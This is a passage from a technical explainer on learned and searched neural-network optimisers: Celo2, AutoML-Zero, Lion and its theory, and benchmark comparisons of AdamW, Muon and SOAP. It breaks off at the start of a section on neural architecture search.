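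More of Celo2 is designed by hand than of VeLO. People designed the orthogonalisation, the normalisation and the division of labour with AdamW, and the user sets the learning rate, its warm-up and decay, and the weight decay. The learned part is an MLP with a few hundred meta-parameters, whose output passes through Muon's machinery. ELO adds a hand-designed expert for the learned optimiser to imitate. The optimisers transferred better as their designers left fewer decisions to the network, as one would expect if the outer loop trains only on tiny tasks. A learned schedule can overfit to the length of those tasks and a learned step size to their scale, but learning a direction that is then normalised leaves less room to overfit.

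The designers may have removed more than necessary, because nobody has yet tested this restricted design with meta-training on VeLO's scale. Huang and colleagues did not have the resources for large-scale meta-training but consider it crucial for broader generalisation. Moudgil and colleagues expect that meta-training on language models would improve Celo2.

Neural network optimisers are also hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues had to study VeLO by experiment, for instance by recording the size of its steps on different models, because its formula is too complex to understand by reading it. The 197 parameters of the smallest MLP are not much easier to interpret. Adam's short update rule is much more useful for working out why a training run diverged, or for proving that one will not.

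## Update rules found as short programs

An outer loop can also search for an update rule written as a formula or a few lines of code, which people can read and analyse as they can Adam. Because such a rule is not a list of numbers, the outer loop generates candidates, trains a network with each and uses the scores to choose the next ones.

### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, defined a small language for update rules. A rule takes two operands, applies a function to each and combines the results:

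```
step = η · b( u₁(op₁), u₂(op₂) )
```

The operands include the gradient g, running averages of the gradient and its square, and constants. The functions u include the square root, the exponential and the sign, and b is an operation such as addition or division. Adam leaves the average gradient unchanged, takes the square root of the average squared gradient, and divides the first by the second. Such a rule takes five choices: two operands, a function for each, and the operation that combines them. Its result can then be an operand in another group of five choices, up to four groups in total. The language contained between a million and a hundred billion rules, depending on which operands and functions Bello and colleagues allowed.

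A recurrent network, the controller, wrote the rules. Training a large model with each one would have taken far too long, so the search used a proxy task, a cheap stand-in for real training. It trained a network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, for one epoch (a pass through the data) at each of seven learning rates and then for five epochs at the best rate. The validation accuracy was the controller's reward. A search usually finished within a day on 100 CPUs. Bello and colleagues then trained a larger network for 300 epochs with dozens of the best rules. Two families stood out:

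```
PowerSign:   step = η · e^(sign(g)·sign(m)) · g
AddSign:     step = η · (1 + sign(g)·sign(m)) · g
```

Here m is the running average of the gradient g. If g is 0.2 and m is also positive, PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72, which gives 0.54, and AddSign doubles it to 0.4. If m is negative, PowerSign shrinks the gradient to 0.07 and AddSign does not change the weight. Both rules store one average per weight, while Adam stores two.

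PowerSign raised the score of Google's translation system on a standard quality measure from 24.5 to 25.0, although Google had tuned that system for Adam. Adam did better on a small language model, where its test perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) was 63.3, compared with 64.8 for PowerSign and 65.2 for AddSign.

### Learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave its search much less to start from. Each candidate is a program with three functions: Setup creates the variables, Predict turns an input into an output, and Learn changes the variables once the right answer is known. The programs are built from 65 school-level mathematical operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector, with no derivatives or ready-made layers. The search therefore looked for the model and the learning rule together.

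AutoML-Zero began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked ten programs at random, copied the best one and mutated the copy by inserting or deleting a line, rewriting a whole function at random, or changing one argument. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a language. Even for fitting a linear function, only about one random program in ten million beat ordinary gradient descent, and that was after Real and colleagues had removed unneeded operations and fixed the number of lines. The search therefore had to be fast, and each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on tiny tasks. Detecting duplicates made the search four times faster. The search ran each program for ten training and ten validation steps and turned its rounded predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same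 fingerprint, the search reused that program's score.

In the best-known experiment, the data came from small "teacher" networks with random weights. When the search used a single teacher, the winning program simply contained that teacher's weights. With 100 teachers it had to learn them, and a two-layer network trained by backpropagation evolved. Its code is equivalent to:

```
h = max(0, M·x)                    hidden signals
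p = v·h                            prediction
d = η·(y − p)  where M·x ≥ 0, otherwise 0
M ← M + (d·v)·xᵀ
v ← v + d
```

For one hidden unit with M = 0.5, v = 0.4, x = 4, a correct answer y = 1 and η = 0.1, the hidden signal is 2, the prediction is 0.8 and d is 0.02. The evolved code raises M by 0.02 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.032, as backpropagation prescribes. But it uses a rough shortcut for v, raising it by 0.02, whereas the true gradient step would also multiply by the hidden signal and give 0.04. Real and colleagues had also restricted the search to the operations that such a network needs, so it only had to find how to arrange them.

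They then lifted these restrictions and ran 10,000 processes for five days to search for programs that could tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent and tuned with the same amount of computation. The program added noise to the inputs, multiplied two noisy copies of each input together through a weight matrix, scaled the gradient to length one and predicted with the sum of the weights from all training steps. It had only one weight matrix, so there were no earlier layers to pass errors back to. The language could express a deeper network only if the search found each layer separately, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether another method could beat backpropagation in deep networks.

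The evolved programs also depended on the length of training. When Real and colleagues trained for ten epochs on 800 examples, a falling learning rate evolved in all 30 runs. With 100 epochs, it evolved in three.

### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, kept the network and backpropagation fixed and searched only for the function that turns a gradient into a weight change. The function takes the weight, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and can use 45 common mathematical functions. The search could also change how the running averages work, which Bello and colleagues' language had fixed. It started from AdamW because the best of two million random programs was much worse.

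Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one line. A useful change often takes several lines, so the search kept lines that had no effect yet, and by the end these made up about 70% of each program. Before training with a candidate, the search traced how its outputs depended on its inputs and compared the result with earlier programs. About 89% of candidates were duplicates, and skipping them cut the compute roughly tenfold.

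Each remaining candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. A single search ran on 100 chips for three days, generating 200,000 to 300,000 programs and testing 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Five searches starting from AdamW, and another round starting from the best program they found, used about 3,000 chip-days in total.

Real training runs can be more than 10,000 times larger than these proxy tasks. Scores on the proxy tasks sometimes kept rising while scores on larger tasks fell, a form of overfitting. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the proxies, then tested only those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger than the proxies.

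The program they chose had a dozen lines, which they simplified by hand. It squared m, took the square root and divided m by the result, which leaves only the sign of m. It also clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, and removing both did no harm. Two further lines averaged the gradient into a stored variable v with constants near 0.9 and 1.1, which reduces to one average:

```
1.1·(0.9·v + 0.1·g) − 0.1·g = 0.99·v + 0.01·g
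```

The constants that the search had found were 0.899 and 1.109, which would give 0.997·v + 0.003·g, a memory about three times as long. The rounding was thus a small design decision of its own. The simplified rule is Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum":

```
u = 0.9·m + 0.1·g
m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g
θ ← θ − η·( sign(u) + λ·θ )
```

Suppose the momentum m is −0.001 and the gradient g is 0.02. Then u = −0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0011, which is positive, so the weight falls by the full learning rate η, apart from the weight decay λ·θ. A gradient of 200 would have given the same step. The new momentum is −0.00099 + 0.0002 = −0.00079, which is still negative, so a step that used the sign of an ordinary momentum with the constant 0.99 would have raised the weight. Lion's momentum averages over many steps, but the latest gradient counts ten times as much in the step as in the momentum. In *Symbolic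 Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, this improved the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Lion reached 80.77% and AdamW 80.12%, while versions of Lion with a single constant reached 79.54% and 79.90%.

Chen, Liang and colleagues published these gains in 2023:

| Task | Baseline | Result with Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet without heavy image distortion | AdamW | Accuracy higher by 1.96 points |
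| Vision transformers pretrained on 300 million images | AdamW | Same accuracy with up to five times less computation |
| Matching images to text, then classifying ImageNet without further training | Adafactor | 88.3%, against 85.7% |
| Generating images of 256×256 pixels | AdamW | Same quality in 2.3 times fewer steps |
| Language models with up to 7.5 billion weights | Adafactor | Same perplexity, slightly better answers from one example |

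Lion's gains were small on older convolutional networks and shrank when training used strong image distortion. Lion works best with large batches. Its best batch size for ViT-B/16 was 4,096 images, compared with 256 for AdamW, and Chen, Liang and colleagues expected it to have no advantage over AdamW at batch sizes below 64. Lion stores one average per weight, so it could train that model on eight chips where AdamW needed sixteen. The same study tested PowerSign and AddSign on vision transformers, and both did worse than all five hand-designed optimisers. All these comparisons predate Muon.

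### The problem that Lion solves

Lion came without any theory. Liu, in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, recalls that his group at first did not believe it was a right algorithm and tried hard to find more principled variants. Instead, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, showed that the rule solves a definite problem:

```
minimise L(θ)   subject to   |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ  for every weight
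```

Rearranging Lion's last line shows where the limit comes from:

```
θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ + ηλ·( −sign(u)/λ )
```

Each step moves every weight a fraction ηλ of the way towards either 1/λ or −1/λ. A weight that starts between these limits stays between them. With λ = 10, η = 0.001 and a positive u, a weight of 0.05 moves 1% of the way towards −0.1 and becomes 0.0485. A weight of 0.25 is outside the limits and shrinks to 0.2485 even if u pushes it upwards. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were within the limits after about 200 steps.

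They also show the effect on the solution using the loss (θ₁ − 1.5)² + θ₂². At λ = 0.5 the box extends to 2, so Lion can reach the minimum at 1.5. At λ = 1.5 it ends at 0.67, so the loss cannot fall below 0.69. In AdamW, weight decay pulls steadily on every weight, but in Lion it also sets a hard limit on each weight's size. Chen, Liang and colleagues had used λ = 10 for a vision transformer, a limit of 0.1, and λ = 0.01 for their largest language model, a limit of 100, which probably never mattered.

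It remains to show that Lion reduces the loss inside the box. The loss may rise for a while, because momentum can carry a weight past its best value. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a related quantity that never rises, called a Lyapunov function. For one weight it is L(θ) + c·(|m| + λθm), where c is a positive constant. Because the sum never rises, any rise in the loss must come with at least as large a fall in the second term. That term cannot be negative, because λθ lies between −1 and 1 inside the box, so the loss cannot rise indefinitely. This argument treats training as continuous motion, but with real steps the quantity still falls if the learning rate is small enough. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) adds that Lion approaches a point of zero gradient at the same rate as SGD.

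This analysis also helped to explain Muon, a hand-designed optimiser. Replacing the sign in Lion's rule with other functions gives a family of rules, and Chen, Li and Liu showed in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon belongs to it. Muon with weight decay limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, whereas Lion with weight decay limits the size of each weight. *Lions and Muons* (2025) derives both optimisers from the Frank-Wolfe method, which handles constraints by moving towards the point in the allowed region where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between Lion and Muon steps.

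### Searches on small budgets

Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Neural Optimizer Equation, Decay Function, and Learning Rate Schedule Joint Evolution*, searched for the update formula and its learning-rate schedule together, and discarded bad candidates early. Each rule first had to minimise a simple sum of squares, which takes almost no computation. It then trained a small network for 800 steps at each of seven learning rates, and the search dropped it if the training accuracy never passed 25%. Several surviving rules beat Adam on other image tasks.

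Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, built each candidate from one to four of seven standard terms, such as the gradient, its sign or Adam's ratio, each with its own coefficient. The candidates also included a learning-rate schedule and settings such as Adam's bias correction. A population of 50 evolved for 50 generations in December 2025, which took about 13 hours on one graphics chip. Each candidate trained small convolutional networks for 500 steps on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The winner was:

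```
step = η·( 0.73·sign(g) + 3.63·m/(√v + ε) )        η = 0.0012
```

With a steady gradient, Adam's ratio is close to 1, so the weight moves by 4.36 × 0.0012 = 0.0052, about five times Adam's default step. The winner also dropped the bias correction and used a warm-up, which fits *Adam Simplified*'s argument that the correction is a hidden schedule. In the final 1,000-step comparison, it scored 0.895 on a measure based mainly on test accuracy, against 0.872 for Adam. This is weak evidence for a better rule, because the search selected candidates by test accuracy on the same three datasets, Marfinetz does not report tuning Adam's learning rate, and the comparison left out Lion.

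*Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (Finkelstein and Brum, July 2026) used symbolic regression, a search for formulas that minimise an error. The formulas could combine 22 quantities, including the averages inside the standard optimisers, in expressions of a fixed depth, which allows about 1.71 × 10⁶⁵ rules. For each of ten mathematical functions and three small networks, the search evolved a population of up to 100 rules, and each rule had ten epochs to train the network to fit the function.

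The best evolved rule beat the best of eight tuned standard optimisers in 25 of the 30 cases, and reduced the error in those cases by 44.47% overall. That figure excludes the five failures, four of which were on the largest network. In one failure, the evolved rule's error was more than twice the baseline's. The baselines were also weaker than they appear, because the learning rates tried for Adam stopped at 0.0001, a tenth of its default, and Adam was never the best baseline. Finkelstein and Brum did not test the winning formulas on larger networks or longer runs. The formulas also differed from task to task, so they are rules for particular problems, like a learned optimiser meta-trained on only one task.

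### Programs and neural optimisers compared

| Result of the search | Form | Computation for the search | Largest language model in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Three-line formula | About 3,000 TPU-days | 7.5 billion weights |
| VeLO | Neural network | About 120,000 TPU-days | 8 billion weights, unstable |
| Celo2 | Neural network with hand-designed normalisation | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights |
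| Marfinetz's rule | Two-term formula | 13 GPU-hours | None |

The compute figures are only roughly comparable because the chips differ. Lion's search used less computation than VeLO's mainly because its proxy tasks were short and most candidates were duplicates.

Lion stores one number per weight, compared with four for Celo2, and needs almost no extra computation. Its shortness also made the mathematical analysis possible. Longer programs lose much of this advantage. Real and colleagues had to remove lines one by one to understand their evolved code. Sometimes a learning rate was hidden in an expression, such as the product of a vector with itself, that happened to have a good value on the search tasks. That value would be wrong on other tasks, so they had to replace such expressions with tunable constants.

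A short formula has less room to overfit than a network, but the search still overfit its proxy tasks, so the larger test tasks probably contributed as much to Lion's transfer as the short formula did. Like Celo2, Lion chooses only a direction and leaves the step size to a learning rate that the user tunes.

The language limits what a program search can find. Chen, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 functions favour rules that resemble existing ones and cannot express advanced methods that use curvature. Adding conditions, loops and new functions brought no improvement in their early tests. Newer searches often let a language model write the candidates in an ordinary programming language, which removes much of this restriction.

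## How much faster than Adam an optimiser can be

A new optimiser, whether searched, learned or hand-designed, is judged by whether it beats a hand-designed baseline, usually AdamW. Designers of new hand-designed optimisers have often reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the baseline, but most of these gains shrink when somebody else repeats the comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. The largest speedup was 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion weights, and it fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

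### Why claimed speedups shrink

The most common fault is a badly tuned baseline. Many optimiser papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, which matches the speedup claimed for several new optimisers. On a model with 300 million weights, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's validation loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Muon reached 3.224, so changing those two settings reduced the loss almost as much as then switching to Muon.

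Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

A comparison can be misleading even when the baseline is tuned. The Sophia paper, which introduced an optimiser that estimates curvature, tuned AdamW's learning rate and reported a twofold speedup. But its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup on models with fewer than half a billion weights.

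The ranking of two optimisers can also change late in training. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, and the loss curves may cross several times as it falls. The cause is the same as in short-horizon bias. Wen and colleagues therefore compared only the final losses of complete runs.

### Ten alternatives at four model sizes

The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. A 2022 study found that this ratio makes the best use of a given amount of computation.

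For each optimiser, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept the change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, repeating this until no change did. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For models with 1.2 billion weights, they extrapolated the settings from the smaller models.

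They measured speedup by how much more text AdamW would need to match each of the other optimisers, which they estimated by fitting a curve to AdamW's final losses. For example, the smallest model reached a loss of 3.529 with AdamW and 3.464 with Muon on the same text. AdamW reached 3.409 with twice the text, so it would need roughly 1.4 times the text to match Muon.

| Final validation loss | 130M weights, 1× data | 130M, 8× | 520M, 1× | 520M, 8× |
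|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.529 | 3.262 | 3.110 | 2.913 |
| NAdamW | 3.531 | 3.251 | 3.100 | 2.907 |
| Lion | 3.552 | 3.252 | 3.108 | 2.915 |
| Muon | 3.464 | 3.240 | 3.073 | 2.900 |
| SOAP | 3.487 | 3.240 | 3.079 | 2.899 |
| Kron | 3.492 | 3.239 | 3.084 | 2.900 |

NAdamW is AdamW with a momentum that gives the latest gradient extra weight. The last three optimisers are matrix-based, meaning they multiply the gradient matrix by other matrices instead of rescaling each entry separately. SOAP, for instance, rotates the gradient into coordinates in which its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.

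Matrix-based optimisers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million weights. Rules that treat each weight separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast. Lion, the best-known product of a program search, was never more than about 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but this comparison did not reproduce the larger gains its designers published. Muon led with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, and SOAP and Kron overtook it beyond that.

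At 1.2 billion weights, Muon, SOAP and NAdamW were all about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. The average score on ten tests of language understanding was 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW. The speedup is only approximate because Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings, which came within 0.003 of the best loss in the one case they checked. By the fitted formula for AdamW, a speedup of 1.1 times at this size, with eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.005.

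They also fitted formulas that predict a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the formulas are typically off by 0.003 to 0.005 even on the data they were fitted to.

### Tokens and seconds

Token counts leave out the time the optimiser itself takes. Wen and colleagues justified counting tokens by citing earlier work that had cut the overhead of matrix-based methods below 10%. But if AdamW needs 1.1 times as many tokens as Muon and each Muon step takes 10% longer, training takes the same time with either.

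*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on a single graphics chip, using two language models with 18 and 34 million weights and two small image classifiers. On the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. In the same amount of time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, where its average loss over the run was 3% to 7% lower. Muon's optimiser step took 56% to 70% of the training time, while AdamW's took 6% to 9%.

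These shares are extreme because the language models processed only 4,096 tokens per step. Orthogonalising a matrix takes the same time whatever the batch size, so it takes up a smaller share of each step when batches are larger. *DMuon* (2026) reduces the share further by dividing the matrices among many chips, which brings the time per step within a few percent of AdamW's. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon had the lower loss per step on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights, while AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. Whether Muon saves time therefore depends on the software as well as on the update rule.

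### AlgoPerf

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, because the field had no convincing standard protocol for comparing training algorithms. Each entry must train a set of networks to fixed validation targets on identical hardware, and only the time taken counts. Entrants can change the rule for updating the weights, the selection of training examples and the batch size, but not the networks.

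AlgoPerf has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants supply one range of settings for all tasks, and the organisers try several of them on each task and count the best. Under self-tuning, one fixed configuration must work on every task. Runs are allowed 1.5 times as long as under external tuning, but any search during the run counts towards that time. The first competition also used modified versions of the tasks, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), including a different activation function in a network that reconstructs medical scans. A similar change broke the first LSTM optimiser.

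*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 entries under the self-tuning rules. The nine tasks included language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification. For each entry, the organisers plot the share of tasks on which it reached the target within each multiple of the fastest entry's time. The score is the area under this curve, and an entry that was fastest on all nine tasks would get 1.

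| Rank | Entry | Score | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.568 | 6 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | 0.519 | 6 |
| 4 | NAdamW | 0.451 | 5 |
| 6 | Muon, written in PyTorch | 0.423 | 4 |
| 10 | Muon, written in JAX (Google's library) | 0.285 | 3 |
| 11 | Lion | 0.278 | 4 |

Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the falling learning rate with an average of the weights over the run. It won overall but missed the target on the language model, where Muon succeeded. AdEMAMix, which adds a slow second momentum to AdamW, came second. This version mistakenly phased in the second momentum over 500,000 steps in runs planned for at most 113,000, so the momentum was barely used and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW.

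The ranking depends on the targets the organisers set. With targets 12% easier, Muon would have risen from sixth place to first. Different settings account for 0.109 of the 0.139 gap between the two Muon entries' scores, and more efficient code accounts for the rest.

Lion was the only update rule in the list found by program search. Nobody entered an optimiser that is itself a neural network, although the rules would allow one because each entry supplies its own function for updating the weights. The closest substitute for such an entry is Rezk and colleagues' independent test of VeLO on four MLCommons tasks, where Adam reached more of the training targets than VeLO did.

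Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings each for Muon, NAdamW and two other optimisers on all nine tasks. They scored each optimiser by dividing the time allowed by the time it needed, which they sometimes estimated from an unfinished run, and averaged the scores across tasks. With the best setting for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51, so Muon was about 1.3 times as fast. With the best single setting for all nine, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found Muon harder to tune. With one setting picked at random from 23, Muon's average loss over the run was 13.7% above that of its best setting, against 7.5% for AdamW. With the best of ten randomly picked settings, both figures fell below 1%.

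### Optimisers in large language models

Language-model developers have mostly chosen Muon. In 2025, Wen and colleagues named only one notable exception to AdamW's dominance, Moonshot's Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. By August 2026, Muon was well ahead in Do, Dereich and Jentzen's count of leading models, which includes only those with disclosed optimisers.

DeepSeek chose Muon for its V4 model for faster convergence and more stable training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It kept AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few small parts.

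The best public comparison at this scale comes from the chip company NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The larger one had 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active for any token. Muon and SOAP had lower training losses than AdamW, with SOAP slightly ahead of Muon. The gap widened with the batch size. AdamW deteriorated above 25 million tokens per batch, while the other two stayed stable up to 100 million. Test scores were less consistent:

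| Average score | 30B model: AdamW, 25M batch | 30B: Muon, 25M | 30B: Muon, 75M | 72B model: AdamW, 25M | 72B: Muon, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

At equal batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW on every average, but on the 72-billion model it scored three points lower in mathematics and more than four points higher in coding. Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's steps to the typical size of AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both, instead of tuning it separately for each optimiser. This is a reasonable shortcut for runs this expensive, but Wen and colleagues warn about this kind of transfer.

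Batch size probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Wen and colleagues' best batches for AdamW on small models had about half a million tokens, a fiftieth of the size of NVIDIA's smallest batch. Gradient noise averages out in a large batch, and Khona and colleagues suspect that this makes Adam's running average of the squared gradient unreliable. A larger batch lets a developer spread each step over more chips and finish in fewer steps. Much of Muon's benefit at this scale may therefore be a shorter training run, with a smaller saving in total computation.

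Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, offer another explanation. They applied Muon to different parts of a transformer in turn and traced most of its advantage to the parts that store associations. Text contains a few very common items and many rare ones, and Muon's even steps in all directions help it learn the rare ones. Akhtar and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Muon cut the test loss by 26% on images with categories of very unequal size, compared with 12% on images with balanced categories. But on the unequal categories, accuracy rose by only 2 points for the rarest ones, while overall accuracy rose by 7.

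Muon's success also depended on favourable conditions. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot could use it on a model with a trillion weights partly because the model's mixture-of-experts design kept most matrices small, and partly because older training software happened to store the optimiser's data in a convenient layout. Newer versions of that software no longer use this layout.

### The room left for a better update rule

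A speedup of 1.4 times reaches the same loss with 29% less training data, and one of 1.1 times with 9% less. Either saving is worth a lot of money to a language-model developer, but both speedups are far below the twofold gains in the original papers. Learned optimisers have improved even less on Muon than on AdamW. Celo2 practically tied with a matched version of Muon on a model with 124 million weights, and ELO's small lead at that size disappeared at 1.3 billion.

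The final losses in Wen and colleagues' table look like a ceiling. With 520 million weights and the most data, Muon, SOAP and Kron finished within 0.001 of each other. But these methods are close relatives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. SOAP descends from an optimiser called Shampoo, which without its running averages computes:

```
step = (G·Gᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (Gᵀ·G)^(−1/4)
```

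Each of the two outer factors divides every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix G by that value's square root, so together they turn each one into 1. For example, a singular value of 4 becomes 4/(2 × 2) = 1. The result is the orthogonalised gradient, which is Muon's step without momentum.

Comparing existing rules cannot show how fast an undiscovered rule could be. If Wen and colleagues had tested only rules that treat each weight separately, the limit would have appeared to be below 1.2 times Adam's speed, but the matrix-based rules exceeded that using the same gradients.

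Better settings may speed up training more than a better step direction. In the AlgoPerf experiment, tuning for each task made NAdamW about 1.5 times and Muon 2.1 times as fast as their best single settings. These ratios somewhat overstate the benefit of tuning, because they are based on the luckiest of 100 runs on each task and ignore the time the other 99 took. Still, both exceed the 1.3-fold gap between the two optimisers. An optimiser that chose its own step size well on unfamiliar tasks could gain more than one with a slightly better direction. VeLO attempted this but became unstable on large models, and Celo2 went back to having the user set the learning rate.

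All these experiments also use the standard gradient, though Sophia alone adds curvature estimates. They cannot show how much a network would gain from a different error signal or a different architecture.

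## Neural architecture search

The optimisers compared so far all trained networks that people had designed. Neural architecture search keeps backpropagation and the optimiser fixed and uses the outer loop to choose the network.

### Search space, search strategy and performance estimate

People first define the set of allowed networks, called the search space. If a network has three positions and each can hold one of four operations, the space has 4³ = 64 networks. For images, the operations are mostly convolutions with filters of various sizes, and pooling, which replaces a patch of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. Published spaces are far larger. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) used a space of 1.6 × 10²⁹ networks to design whole networks of 12 layers. Most later searches design only a cell, a small block of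 operations, and people decide how many copies to stack.

The search strategy determines which networks to try next, and the performance estimate indicates how good each one is. Most of the computation goes into the estimate. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, put the average for one CIFAR-10 network at about 4 GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes if poor networks are stopped early, and 0.8 minutes if all candidates share one set of weights. The field has largely moved from full training to shared weights, which make the estimates less reliable.

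### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started the modern line of work. Their controller, an LSTM, describes a convolutional network one choice at a time: the height and width of a layer's filters, their number, and which earlier layers feed into it. A graphics chip trains the network for 50 epochs. Its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images, cubed, is the reward R. Accuracy has no gradient with respect to the controller's choices, so Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning rule:

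```
gradient for the controller = average of (R − b) · ∇ log P(choices)
```

P is the probability the controller gave to the choices it made, and b is a running average of earlier results. Suppose b is 0.75. A network with 92% accuracy has a reward of 0.92³ = 0.779, so its choices become more likely. One with 90% accuracy has a reward of 0.729, so its choices become less likely. Cubing the accuracy increases the difference between the two networks from 0.02 to 0.05.

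Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, and the best had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. They had chosen the positions of the pooling layers themselves, and they then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which brought the error down to 3.65%. The best comparable hand-designed network had an error of 3.74%, and a newer design had 3.46%. The search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that it ran for two weeks, while Pham and colleagues list 21 to 28 days, so it took between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

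*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reduced the compute needed for search by using a similar controller to design cells, small blocks that are stacked to form a network. It ran the search on CIFAR-10, where networks train quickly. The best cell, NASNet-A, also worked on ImageNet when more copies were stacked. The search took 450 GPUs for three to four days.

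Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same space with evolution. They began with 100 random networks. In each cycle, they copied the best of 25 networks drawn at random, changed one operation or connection in the copy, trained it for 25 epochs and deleted the oldest network. They repeated this until they had trained 20,000 networks. AutoML-Zero later adopted the same cycle.

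Ordinary tournament selection deletes the worst of the sampled networks. Real and colleagues suggest that deleting the oldest network instead helps because training is noisy. A mediocre network may score well once by luck, and under the ordinary rule it can stay in the population for the whole search and produce many offspring. Deletion by age removes it after 100 cycles, so its design survives only if copies of it also train well.

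The search ran on 450 GPUs for seven days. Its best network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet with 87 million weights, compared with 82.7% for NASNet-A and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. A version with 469 million weights set a record of 83.9%. Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with identical training code. Evolution was ahead early on. Reinforcement learning had caught up in accuracy by 20,000 networks, though the networks it found needed more computation to run. Both beat random search. This experiment is the best evidence from the period that the choice of search strategy matters, but few groups had the computing resources to repeat it.

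### Weight sharing

Zoph and Le's search trained each network, recorded a single score and threw the weights away. Pham and colleagues' method, ENAS, reuses weights across candidates. It builds one large network, the supernet, which contains every operation that a candidate could have at every position, each with its own weights. A candidate is a path through the supernet. If layer 4 of two candidates applies a 3×3 convolution to the output of layer 2, both use the same filters, so training either candidate changes both.

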